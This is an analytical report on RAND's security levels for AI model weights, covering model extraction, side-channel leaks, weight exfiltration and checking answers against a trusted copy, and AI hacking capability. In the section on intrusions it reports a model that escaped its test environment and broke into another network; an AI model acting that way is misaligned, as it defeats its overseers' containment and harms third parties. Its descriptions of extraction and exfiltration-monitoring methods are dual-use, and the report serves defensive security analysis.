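Distillation copies a model's abilities from answers the developer meant to give, but a running model can also leak information the developer never intended to release. In model extraction, a customer calculates some of the model's parameters from its answers. Someone watching a user's encrypted traffic may be able to use side channels, such as packet size and timing, to tell what the user asked or which model replied. An attacker who has broken into a server running the model may be able to send the weights out inside ordinary answers.

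Critics often treat these leaks as one problem, but RAND's benchmarks handle them quite differently.

| Leak | What the attacker needs | Measures up to SL3 | Added at SL4 | Added at SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | A customer account | Request limits for each login, blocking of suspicious queries | Small random changes to outputs | Sealed hardware that limits fine-tuning and cannot output weights |
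| Side channels | A view of the traffic, or equipment near the machines | Separate machines for weights, sweeps for hidden devices | Protection from the simplest eavesdropping on equipment | Constant inference time, noise and delays on outside connections |
| Weights in outgoing traffic | Control of a server that runs the model | Alerts for unusual output, optional output limits on researchers' tools | Hardware cap on all output, confidential computing | Isolated network or sealed hardware |

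Most of the strong protection starts at SL4, which is above the reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Calculating parameters from answers

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attack to extract precise, nontrivial information from commercial language models through ordinary API access. The attack targeted the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

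This layer is a single matrix multiplication, z = Wh, where h is the internal state, a list of d numbers, and z is the much longer list of scores. Because every z comes from only d numbers, the score lists can vary in only d independent directions, however many an attacker collects. The attacker can count these directions to find d, the model's width, and can recover W from the same data, up to a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the outputs.

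For under $20, the team recovered the whole last-layer matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. Even an OC1 amateur could afford the $20 attack. But the attack recovers only the last layer, which isn't enough to run the model. Earlier layers are harder to recover this way because the model applies many nonlinear steps between them and the scores.

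RAND cites the extraction of OpenAI's matrices as an example of the attack. Its experts' opinions on whether an attacker could recover a full model ranged from "very easy to obviously infeasible". RAND also cites COMP-128-1, an algorithm that early mobile networks used to authenticate phones. Its designers meant it to resist this kind of attack, but repeated queries still revealed the secret key. The comparison is of limited use because that key was 128 bits, whereas a 2-terabyte weight file contains 16 trillion.

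RAND does address model extraction. At SL3, it tells companies to look for queries that seem designed to reconstruct a model, and at SL4 it adds random changes to outputs, which should make the attack harder. But RAND can be criticized for waiting until SL4 to introduce this fairly cheap measure. One of the interfaces it approves for SL3 can return the raw scores, so a company could meet the benchmark while giving customers the numbers that make extraction easier.

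The attack has demonstrably exposed a detail of the model's architecture. RAND's 2024 levels aren't designed to protect architectures, but its 2026 insight levels do cover them.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

RAND treats side channels mainly as a route to the weights. Electronic equipment gives off heat, sound and radio signals that depend on what it is computing. In one experiment RAND cites, researchers used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. Many experts thought such signals were too slow to carry a whole weight file, but a thief who gets the key can decrypt a stolen copy.

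More recent studies of language models have mostly measured a different loss, that of users' privacy. Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but each encrypted packet is as long as the original text plus a roughly constant amount. An observer on the same Wi-Fi network or at the user's internet provider can therefore see a pattern of sizes and delays that depends on the answer. In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27 percent of responses and infer the topic of 53 percent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

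*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether someone watching encrypted traffic could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained classifiers to recognise the topic from it. They kept a fifth of the money-laundering questions out of training to test whether the classifiers could recognise new wordings.

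For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent on a measure of how well it found the target conversations without raising false alarms. Scores for the models from Google and Amazon were lower, between 71 and 84 percent. For the same 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or projected that an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering.

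This projection is uncertain because the test set contained only about 2,300 unrelated conversations, judging by the published percentages. A single false alarm among them would have lowered the projected share of correct alarms from 100 percent to under 5 percent. McDonald and Bar Or recommend a conservative reading, though they point out that a real observer could collect more training data or watch the same person over several conversations.

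McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Adding random text to each packet lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. In simulations, sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2 to 94.8 percent, and adding fake packets lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 percent but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. They thought the random text probably made the attack impractical with current techniques, even though the score remained high.

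The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes by October, while some other providers declined or never replied. All the measurements predate these fixes, so they don't show how exposed those four companies' users are now.

Traffic can also reveal which model is answering. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a classifier using only the size, direction and timing of packets identified the correct model, out of ten, 97.7 percent of the time. It identified the type of request, such as coding or summarising, 76.7 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing among six types. When several AI agents worked together, it identified their task with up to 90.7 percent accuracy.

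The ten models were small, freely available ones that Pouryousef and colleagues ran on their own server, and the classifier was trained on labelled traffic from all ten. A spy couldn't collect such examples from an unreleased model without already having access to it. Commercial services also differ in how they package and send answers. *NetEcho* (2025) describes six ways for traffic to leak information across seven common set-ups and defences, so results from one server may not carry over to another.

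RAND's main measure against timing attacks is constant inference time at SL5, so the time a computation takes doesn't depend on the values of the weights. This protects the weights, but a long answer still produces more traffic than a short one. The noise and delays that SL5 adds to outside connections might obscure this difference. However, no level is meant to keep users' conversations private, so a company could reach SL5 and still reveal what its customers talk about.

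Critics are therefore right that RAND's scale neglects users' privacy, but this is a weak criticism of a scale for preventing weight theft. Companies can also reduce this leak without reaching SL5, as four did with fixes they introduced in 2025. RAND does have specific measures against side channels that expose keys or weights, though the strongest are at a level it thought no company could yet reach.

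### How quickly the weights could leave

The weights are already in the memory of any server running the model, so an attacker who controls the server doesn't have to calculate them. The difficulty is getting such a large file out unnoticed, so the speed of the connection matters.

A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits. Sending it at 1 gigabit per second would take about 4.4 hours, and a security team might not notice in time. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 185 days, which would give the team many more chances to find the intruder.

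SL4 goes further, with a hardware cap that limits all data leaving the weight store each year to a small share of the weights' size. RAND suggests 5 percent, which for this file would be 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second, so a full copy would take 20 years. RAND advises companies to leave a wide margin when they set such limits, because a thief can often store each weight less precisely and still have a good model. It suggests treating the file as at least ten times smaller than it is. At a tenth of the size, a copy would take two years under the SL4 cap and about 19 days at 1 megabit per second.

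A busy public service can't work within limits like these. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues write in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) that providers often move hundreds of gigabytes of data in and out of their data centres each day. Suppose a provider moves 300 gigabytes a day, or about 70 billion tokens of text, and a third of it is outgoing. A connection of 1 megabit per second carries only 10.8 gigabytes a day, so the provider could send only about a tenth of its output. Under the SL4 cap, the provider would use up a year's allowance in one day.

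A separate limit for each server wouldn't solve the problem. If an attacker controlled 10,000 servers and took a different part of the file from each, every server would have to send only 200 megabytes, which takes 27 minutes at 1 megabit per second. RAND therefore applies its cap to the combined output of all connections, but this also makes the cap hard to reconcile with a popular product.

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about rate limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that needn't hinder legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to such work. Both views make sense if the experts had different uses in mind. A researcher who runs experiments on a model may need only a few summary numbers back, so a tight limit would hardly affect the work, but a public API sells the model's output, so the same limit would restrict what customers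 can buy.

RAND's figures also allow a larger share of data to leave in one version of SL5 than in the SL4 example, even though SL5 is the higher level. That version keeps the weights on an isolated network and lets up to 50 gigabytes leave it each month. This adds up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 30 percent of a 2-terabyte file, compared with 5 percent in the SL4 example. At SL5 several people must approve each transfer, so the company relies more on their judgement than on the cap. RAND says that setting the SL4 threshold more accurately will take further research.

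Below SL4, much less stops this kind of theft. At SL3, an output limit is one of three ways to restrict researchers' access to weights, and RAND's example would let a server send out 400 kilobytes an hour. For public access, the company relies on monitoring and a limit on each account. RAND estimates that a thief limited to 100 tokens per second would need months, which is very cautious for a single account. A token can carry about 16 bits, so 100 tokens per second come to about 200 bytes per second, and 2 terabytes would take more than 300 years. But with 3,500 accounts, about as many as Alibaba's distillation campaign used at its peak, the theft would take about a month unless the company noticed that the accounts belonged together.

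Confidential computing, another SL4 measure, is meant to keep the weights out of an attacker's reach. The enclave that decrypts them runs only code the company has checked and signed, and this code can output the model's answer but not the weights or their key. An attacker who took over the rest of the server would see only encrypted weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement. In 2024, however, the technology was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips, and existing versions did not protect against physical attacks.

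### Checking answers against a trusted copy

A company that can't send less text can try to limit the information hidden in that text. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose recomputing a random sample of the model's answers on a separate, trusted server. They present this as a way to help companies move from SL3 to SL4 and to lay the groundwork for SL5.

The method works because a language model's apparent randomness is largely reproducible. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random-number generator picks one. The generator starts from a number called a seed. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, the computer should pick the same tokens again.

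The company records the prompt, answer and seed for every request. The trusted server then checks a random sample of these records to see whether an untampered copy of the model would have produced the same answers. Because the server already has the full text, it can check every token in one pass, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating the answer again one token at a time.

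The match is rarely perfect, because computers round numbers as they calculate and chips may add them in a different order depending on their workload. Two untampered runs can therefore occasionally produce different tokens. The checker estimates how likely each token is to have come from an untampered run and flags those that are too unlikely.

This limits how much an attacker can hide. If the checker would accept any of A tokens at a given position in an answer, the choice of token can carry at most log₂ A bits, which is zero for one acceptable token and one bit for two. Without a check, it could carry about 16 bits. In the experiments, rounding left more than one acceptable token at only about 2 percent of positions. If each of those positions had two acceptable tokens, an answer could hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, or one eight-hundredth of the unchecked amount.

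Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four freely available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, they calculated that the check would reduce the information an attacker could hide by more than 99.5 percent, so theft would take at least 200 times as long. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

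In the earlier example, an attacker who used all 100 gigabytes of daily output could remove a 2-terabyte file in 20 days. A 200-fold slowdown would extend this to 11 years, or to 13 months if the attacker needed only a tenth of the data. By then the company might well have found the attacker or replaced the model, and it wouldn't have had to turn away any customers.

False alarms could be a serious problem. The paper gives their rate as 0.01 in one place and 0.01 percent in another. If the company sent out 23 billion tokens a day and checked them all, it would get 230 million false alarms a day at the higher rate and 2.3 million at the lower one. Checking only a sample of messages would reduce the number. If 1 percent of messages contained hidden data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. But the company would still have to combine the scores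 of many tokens before deciding whether to investigate, and Rinberg and colleagues leave each company to decide how to do that.

Commercial systems may also be less predictable than the ones in the test. When the team sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times, the answers branched at about 5 percent of the points they recorded, compared with 0.2 percent for a small Llama model on their own equipment. More branching gives an attacker more room to hide data. The experiments left out speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check, although the team thinks the method can be adapted to it.

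The guarantee holds only if the company keeps the attacker out of the checking server and the records, and stops them from influencing the seeds or predicting which answers it will check. The calculation also assumes there are no side channels, so an attacker who could signal through packet timing would get around the limit. The method doesn't protect against distillation either, because a rival can train on honest answers, which the checker would not flag.

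RAND addressed the risk of weights leaving through a company's own network by including output limits and confidential computing among the central measures of SL4. But it didn't explain in its 2024 benchmarks how to apply a strict output cap to a busy public API. Recomputing answers to check them could help fill that gap. The benchmarks don't include this check, so a company could complete the whole SL4 list without doing it.

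## Do the attacker tiers still hold when AI can hack?

RAND defines its attacker tiers by the people, time and money available for an attack, but critics object that AI can now do much of a hacker's work faster and for less money. If a criminal group can pay for AI with skills that only governments used to have, a company that prepared for criminals may be less secure than its level suggests.

AI hacking is a bigger problem for RAND's lists of defences than for its goals. RAND chose the defences partly by estimating what each tier of attacker could do in 2024, and AI has become much better at hacking since then.

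### How RAND decided which level a defence belongs to

RAND used its experts' feasibility scores, which run from 1 to 5, to help assign defences to levels. It generally put the defence against an attack in the lowest level whose attacker tier scored above 1. If OC1 and OC2 attackers scored 1 on an attack and OC3 attackers scored 2, the defence would first appear in SL3.

The table shows what happens to an invented attack when AI tools make it easier.

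| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defence first appears in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | SL4 |
| Scores with better AI tools | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |

A company that completed the SL3 list in 2024 would not have this defence, because RAND had put it in SL4. Once crime syndicates can carry out the attack, the defence belongs in SL3 by RAND's rule, so completing the 2024 list no longer meets SL3's goal.

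The company might still stop the attack. The scores assume a target with only SL1 protections, and a score of 2 is still low. A company at SL3 has many other defences that could make up for the missing one. RAND also adjusted its lists after consulting experts, partly to provide backup defences, so the lists don't follow from the scores alone. A higher score is therefore a good reason to review a list, but it doesn't prove that a company following the list is insecure.

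Because RAND rounded the scores, the rule could also move a defence by a whole level after a slight shift in expert opinion. But if AI raised an OC3 score from 2 to 5, the defence would stay in SL3, even though the attack had become much more likely to succeed. The company might then need a stronger version of a defence it already had.

The most important attack vectors to watch are the eight that RAND highlighted as feasible only for OC4 or OC5. If AI makes any of them feasible for OC3 attackers, SL3 will have to include defending against it, and outside assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly SL3. AI could also make easier attacks feasible for OC1 and OC2, which would affect companies at the lower security levels.

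Better hacking models will affect some of the 38 attack vectors more than others. They do little to help a gang carry out an armed break-in, but they could make it much easier to exploit faulty software or stolen passwords. RAND's experts disagreed relatively little about digital attacks like these, so some of the 2024 scores they most agreed on may be the first to go out of date. RAND warned that its scores described current feasibility and that some might change substantially.

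### How well AI hacks in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without human help. One of these, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A newer version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

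Both ranges were easier than a real attack on a well-run company, because the model started with access to the network and nobody was defending the network. AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't plant a way in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are more relevant to an attacker who has stolen a model or bypassed its safeguards, and don't show what an ordinary customer could do.

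The NCSC responded the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), describing AI progress as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency also urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A security level that relies on scores from 2024 is one such assessment.

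AISI also estimates the length of hacking task that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, so AISI can no longer use those tasks to find the model's limit.

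However, the longest of these tasks would take an expert 12 hours, whereas even an OC2 attacker has several weeks. The results show that AI has considerable technical skill, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it could keep a secret operation going for months against people trying to stop it.

Irregular, a security company whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, tests models on real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 percent), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent). This supports AISI's finding of a large improvement between the two models, although GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the challenges.

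### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker who breaks into a computer through faulty software has to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined these two skills separately. It combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

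The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262 percent more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to secure software, so organisations were also looking much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much effort. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

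Even so, the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Zero-days are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't fixed.

RAND lists zero-day attacks separately from attacks on known flaws. Both become easier as attackers get better at writing exploits, especially attacks on known flaws, because the attacker doesn't have to find the flaw first. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that the time between discovering a vulnerability and confirming an exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. RAND calls for "frequent" software updates at SL2 and "very frequent" ones at SL3. Updating every two weeks might once have been fast enough, but two weeks is a long time if attackers have a working exploit within hours.

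AI can therefore make a defence inadequate without changing the level it belongs to. An auditor who checks only whether a company has an update policy would miss this.

### Intrusions carried out by AI

AI has also broken into real systems. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes three cases, though its publisher, the consultancy Booz Allen, has a commercial interest in cyber defence. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. In July 2026, in what is now known as the Hugging Face incident, a model being tested found unknown vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's network. In August, suspected Chinese state attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country.

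The Hugging Face incident is the most relevant to RAND's scores because the model found new flaws and completed the intrusion without a human hacker directing it. The August case is less informative about the tiers because leading Chinese state groups could already run OC4 operations. Their use of AI doesn't show that it would let a weaker group run them too.

According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in summer 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. A company that had properly implemented RAND's SL1 and SL2 measures should have been able to stop many of these intrusions.

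Criminals have also started using AI agents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use software that security teams built to test their own defences, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. But the NCSC found that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools offered a typical attacker nothing new.

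The NCSC's evidence suggests that most attackers have so far used AI to make more attacks rather than better ones, though the test results suggest that better attacks are possible. Criminals may not yet have the best models, or may not need them while so many companies still have old weaknesses. Public evidence also tends to miss the most skilful attacks because, as RAND notes, state operations often go undiscovered for years.

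### What an attacker's budget now buys

In RAND's tiers, money and skilled labour increase together. AI could let an attacker with little money do far more work than RAND assumed.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the last two models. An OC1 amateur with $1,000 could pay for 11 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek.

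If the ten professionals in an OC3 operation each worked 160 hours a month for three months, they would work 4,800 hours in total. AISI estimates that an attack like The Last Ones takes 20 hours, so they would have time for 240. With Opus, 240 attempts would cost about $20,400, or 2 percent of the $1 million OC3 budget.

This calculation shows that RAND's dollar figures could become a poor guide to an attacker's technical ability, but not that $20,400 buys an OC3 operation. These models got only part of the way through The Last Ones, and many attempts on a weakly defended network are not equivalent to a team's sustained work against a well-defended one. Better models may also cost more to run.

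RAND made a related point about states, using the example of a tool for taking control of a computer through the Chrome browser. The estimated cost to buy or develop one might be $500,000, but a state that had already paid for such tools could reuse them, so its next attack would cost much less. A downloadable AI model gives small groups a similar advantage, because its developer has already paid for the training and the attacker pays only to run it.

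At $500,000, the Chrome attack would be within an OC3 budget but 50 times an OC2 budget. If AI cut the price to $10,000, an OC2 attacker could just afford it. RAND would then have reason to raise the OC2 score, provided the attacker could also use the attack to get closer to the weights.

AISI found that the downloadable models it tested were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If the gap had stayed the same, a downloadable model as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether downloadable models will match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. But a company that waits several years to revise its scores is likely to miss several generations of downloadable models.

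### Insiders with an expert hacker's help

SL3 combines the defences needed against outside crime groups and against insiders, but they may not protect a company against someone who has both a crime group's expertise and an insider's access.

AI could create such an attacker. Suppose a disgruntled researcher knows where the weights are and has a valid login, but doesn't know how to get past the remaining controls. In 2024, that person might have needed an expert accomplice. A capable model could now provide some of the missing skill. AISI's early ranges are relevant here because they start after the attacker has gained access to the network.

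RAND's scores don't fully capture this danger. The score for each attack vector describes whichever OC3 attacker is best at it. An insider might be best at one step of a theft and a crime syndicate at the next, but the scores don't show how likely one attacker is to complete both. SL3 does require outside experts to test insider threats, so a company could find out by giving the testers both an employee's access and the best available AI tools.

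### Why the goals can survive

Defenders of the levels can reply that RAND's tiers depend on an operation's capability, regardless of how many humans run it. One person with 100 AI agents could run an OC3 operation, and so could an AI system acting alone. The goal of SL4 also stays the same if many more attackers become capable of OC4 operations.

This is a good reply, but RAND doesn't say whether the ten professionals who define OC3 have the tools of 2024 or the best tools they can buy today. If they have 2024 tools, OC3 stays fixed and some crime syndicates will exceed it. SL3 would then no longer protect against the syndicates RAND gives as examples. If they have current tools, OC3 operations become more capable every year, and a company has to keep improving its security to stay at SL3.

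The fixed definition would make it easier to compare companies' security over time, but companies and governments would have to keep checking which tier their likely attackers belong to. With the moving definition, "SL3" in 2026 would require more than "SL3" in 2024. OC5 already moves to some extent, because RAND defines OC5 attackers as having expertise years ahead of public knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted all five definitions unchanged in July 2026, so the question remains open.

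AI is also unlikely to give a criminal group everything that an OC4 attacker has, because OC4 operations include spies, physical break-ins, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, as well as hacking. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that AI systems may now rival some of the most sophisticated and best-resourced hackers, which may be true of their work on software. A criminal group with an excellent hacking model might therefore match OC4 on a few attack vectors and remain at OC3 on the rest. Separate scores for each vector can describe this mixture much better than a single tier.

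A security level provides less protection when attacks become more common, even if its goal stays the same. Suppose a company has a 95 percent chance of stopping each independent OC4 operation. It would have a 60 percent chance of stopping ten in a row, but less than a 1 percent chance of stopping 100. Real attempts on one company are not independent, because an early attack may alert its defenders. But RAND notes that repeated operations have a higher combined chance of success than its scores show, and cheap AI makes repetition much easier.

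### How much AI helps defenders

RAND's scores combine whether the target has a flaw, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to try. AI can make attackers more capable and, by lowering their costs, more willing. But defenders can also use AI to find and remove flaws, which could lower a score.

They have started to do this on a large scale. Epoch AI reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks used frontier models to do the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Mythos Preview found only a small number of flaws in curl, which is also encouraging because it suggests that repeated checking can leave much less for the next model to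 find.

AI developers have another advantage because they can use their newest models before anyone else and without the safeguards that restrict customers. Criminals who rely on downloadable models will usually have weaker tools than the company they are attacking. This advantage is smaller against a state that has its own strong models or has already stolen the company's.

But a patch helps only after a company installs it, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, and expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up. A mistake by a defensive agent could shut down a service the company depends on, whereas a failed attack often does a criminal little harm.

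RAND's SL3 measures are better suited to AI that can hack than their scores might suggest. RAND tells companies at SL3 to assume attackers may have zero-days and to reduce the number of places where a flaw could expose the weights. Limiting who can reach the weights and requiring a thief to get through two independent layers still help when AI finds a new flaw in one of those layers. Defences that rely on slow attackers, such as leaving time between updates, are much more likely to become inadequate.

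### What RAND would need to update

RAND can keep its goals if it clarifies which tools the attackers have, but the scores and lists need regular revision. The 2026 report has no new assessment of AI hacking for either scale. Its main expert workshop was in May 2025, almost a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The report also no longer lists "direct access to zero-days at scale" separately, though this attack could become feasible for more groups as AI gets better at finding flaws.

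Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did add risks from a company's own AI tools. For example, a coding assistant might reveal secret research to an employee who isn't authorised to see it. ISL4 bans assistants that run outside the company's own systems. These changes address AI more as a source of leaks than as a tool for attackers.

RAND could begin by asking experts to rescore the eight highlighted vectors for OC3, and the digital vectors for OC1 and OC2. Tests could replace some of the experts' guesswork. Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index rates a whole AI system, including the model, its tools, the software that directs it and how independently it can act. This is more useful than testing the model alone, because an attacker can improve the other parts without training a new model. But the index rates only hacking ability, and RAND's tiers also depend on the attacker's access, spies and physical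 resources.

A more direct test for the digital attacks would be to build a network with every defence on the SL3 list and give an AI system an OC3 attacker's budget to break into it. Testers could then repeat the attack with an insider's login. Zero Energy is a step towards this, but AISI designed it to measure what models can do, and a test of SL3 would need to reproduce RAND's defences. If the system regularly reached the weights, RAND would have strong evidence that the 2024 list no longer met its goal.

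## Does writing the levels into many frameworks slow adaptation?

RAND's scale has changed slowly since 2024, but safety frameworks don't seem to have caused the delay. RAND took 26 months to add levels for algorithmic secrets, and its 2024 report records no change to the lists of defences for model weights since the month after publication. The few developers that name the levels in their frameworks are still largely free to choose their own measures, so they can respond to new attacks without waiting for RAND. That freedom also leaves outsiders with little to check.

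### How lock-in could happen

No critic seems to have published the full argument that changing the levels has become too awkward, but its parts appear in statements by RAND, Google, Anthropic, and Stelling and colleagues.

The argument is that when a company names a security level in its framework, it adopts a fixed list of the defences that experts thought necessary in 2024. The company hires staff, buys equipment and writes internal rules to match, and its auditors learn to look for the same measures. When attackers find a new method, RAND can publish a better list, but each company still has to decide to follow it. In the meantime, a security team with a limited budget will tend to spend it on whatever the auditors check.

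The hardest part of adapting may be getting many companies to move together. Google believes its recommended levels will be effective only if the entire frontier AI field applies them. Anthropic likewise treats SL4 as an industry-wide goal that it can't promise to meet alone. A stricter version of the scale would face the same problem, because the first company to adopt it would be paying for defences that its rivals didn't have.

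### What RAND warned about

RAND foresaw some of this. It wrote that its benchmarks were not a complete standard and should inform rather than replace a security team's decisions, and it invited discussion of which protections belong at each level.

RAND also warned that an overly prescriptive framework could "redirect attention from the specific security needs of an organization" to a predefined set of requirements. General cybersecurity frameworks had already moved away from preset levels for a related reason. RAND's example is the Cybersecurity Framework, in which NIST, the US standards institute, guides each organisation to define its own requirements.

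RAND chose preset levels anyway because the theft of a dangerous model could harm people outside the company that held it. When organisations set their own requirements, RAND argued, they can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security takes. That may be acceptable if a company is risking mainly its own money. RAND placed its benchmarks closer to narrow standards such as FIPS 140-3, which covers cryptographic modules. Such standards can be more specific because the systems they cover have a lot in common.

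The benchmarks also depend on standards that RAND doesn't control. Each level from SL1 to SL4 requires a higher stage of a "zero trust" model, under which a network checks every request instead of trusting whoever is already inside. RAND cites version 2.0 of that model, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in April 2023. SL3 adds the measures in NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent. Parts of RAND's lists can therefore go out of date when another organisation revises a standard. But if the benchmarks pointed to the latest edition of each standard, other experts would keep those parts current.

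### How quickly the scale has changed

| Date | Event | Months after the first report |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | RAND publishes the five security levels for weights | 0 |
| June 2024 | RAND corrects the formatting, adds acknowledgments and adds to the appendix on attacks | 1 |
| April 2025 | Dean proposes separate levels for algorithmic secrets | 11 |
| May 2025 | RAND holds its main expert workshop on algorithmic secrets | 12 |
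| March 2026 | A draft standard for SL5 appears | 22 |
| July 2026 | RAND publishes the insight security levels | 26 |

RAND was working on algorithmic secrets within about a year of its first report, and held its workshop a month after Dean's proposal. It published 14 months after the workshop. It didn't need any developer's permission. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the project as independently initiated and funded by RAND's own income and by philanthropic gifts and grants. Research, writing and review seem to have taken most of the time, so RAND might have taken just as long to extend a scale that no company had cited.

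The delay still matters, whatever caused it. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would double more than five times in 26 months.

The lists of defences for weights have changed even less. The 2024 report records only one revision, in June 2024, and the second report kept those lists and built on them. Any measure that goes out of date in WSL3 therefore goes out of date in ISL3 as well. This is a form of lock-in, though it comes from RAND's own design rather than from the companies that cite the levels.

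RAND has meanwhile published other work on AI security. In February 2026 it released a risk-based guide for developers and policy specialists, the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026). *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* by Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) followed in July, ten days after the report on insights. It examines the parts of a generative AI system, from the training data to the customer interface, and identifies 31 classes of weakness, most of which differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws.

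The 2024 report listed only five attack vectors specific to AI. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a weakness is different from a technique for exploiting it, and many weaknesses have nothing to do with stealing weights. But RAND's understanding of AI security has clearly developed since 2024. Neither of these publications is a new edition of the security levels, so a company that follows only the levels could miss what RAND has learned since.

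### What current frameworks take from RAND

Google and Anthropic are the clearest cases of developers whose current frameworks use RAND's levels by name.

| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Date | 17 April 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| RAND document | The 2024 report, with page numbers | None by title, but "RAND SL4" could then mean only the 2024 scale |
| Levels named | SL2 (as the basis for SL2+), SL3 and SL4 | SL4 |
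| Status of the levels | Recommended minimum for the whole field | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| What they should protect | Weights, from theft and unauthorised changes | Models, from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised changes |
| Level for algorithmic secrets | None | None |
| Known changes to security terms since July 2026 | None | None |

METR's compilation of safety policies dates from 2025, so it can't show whether Magic still draws on the 2024 report.

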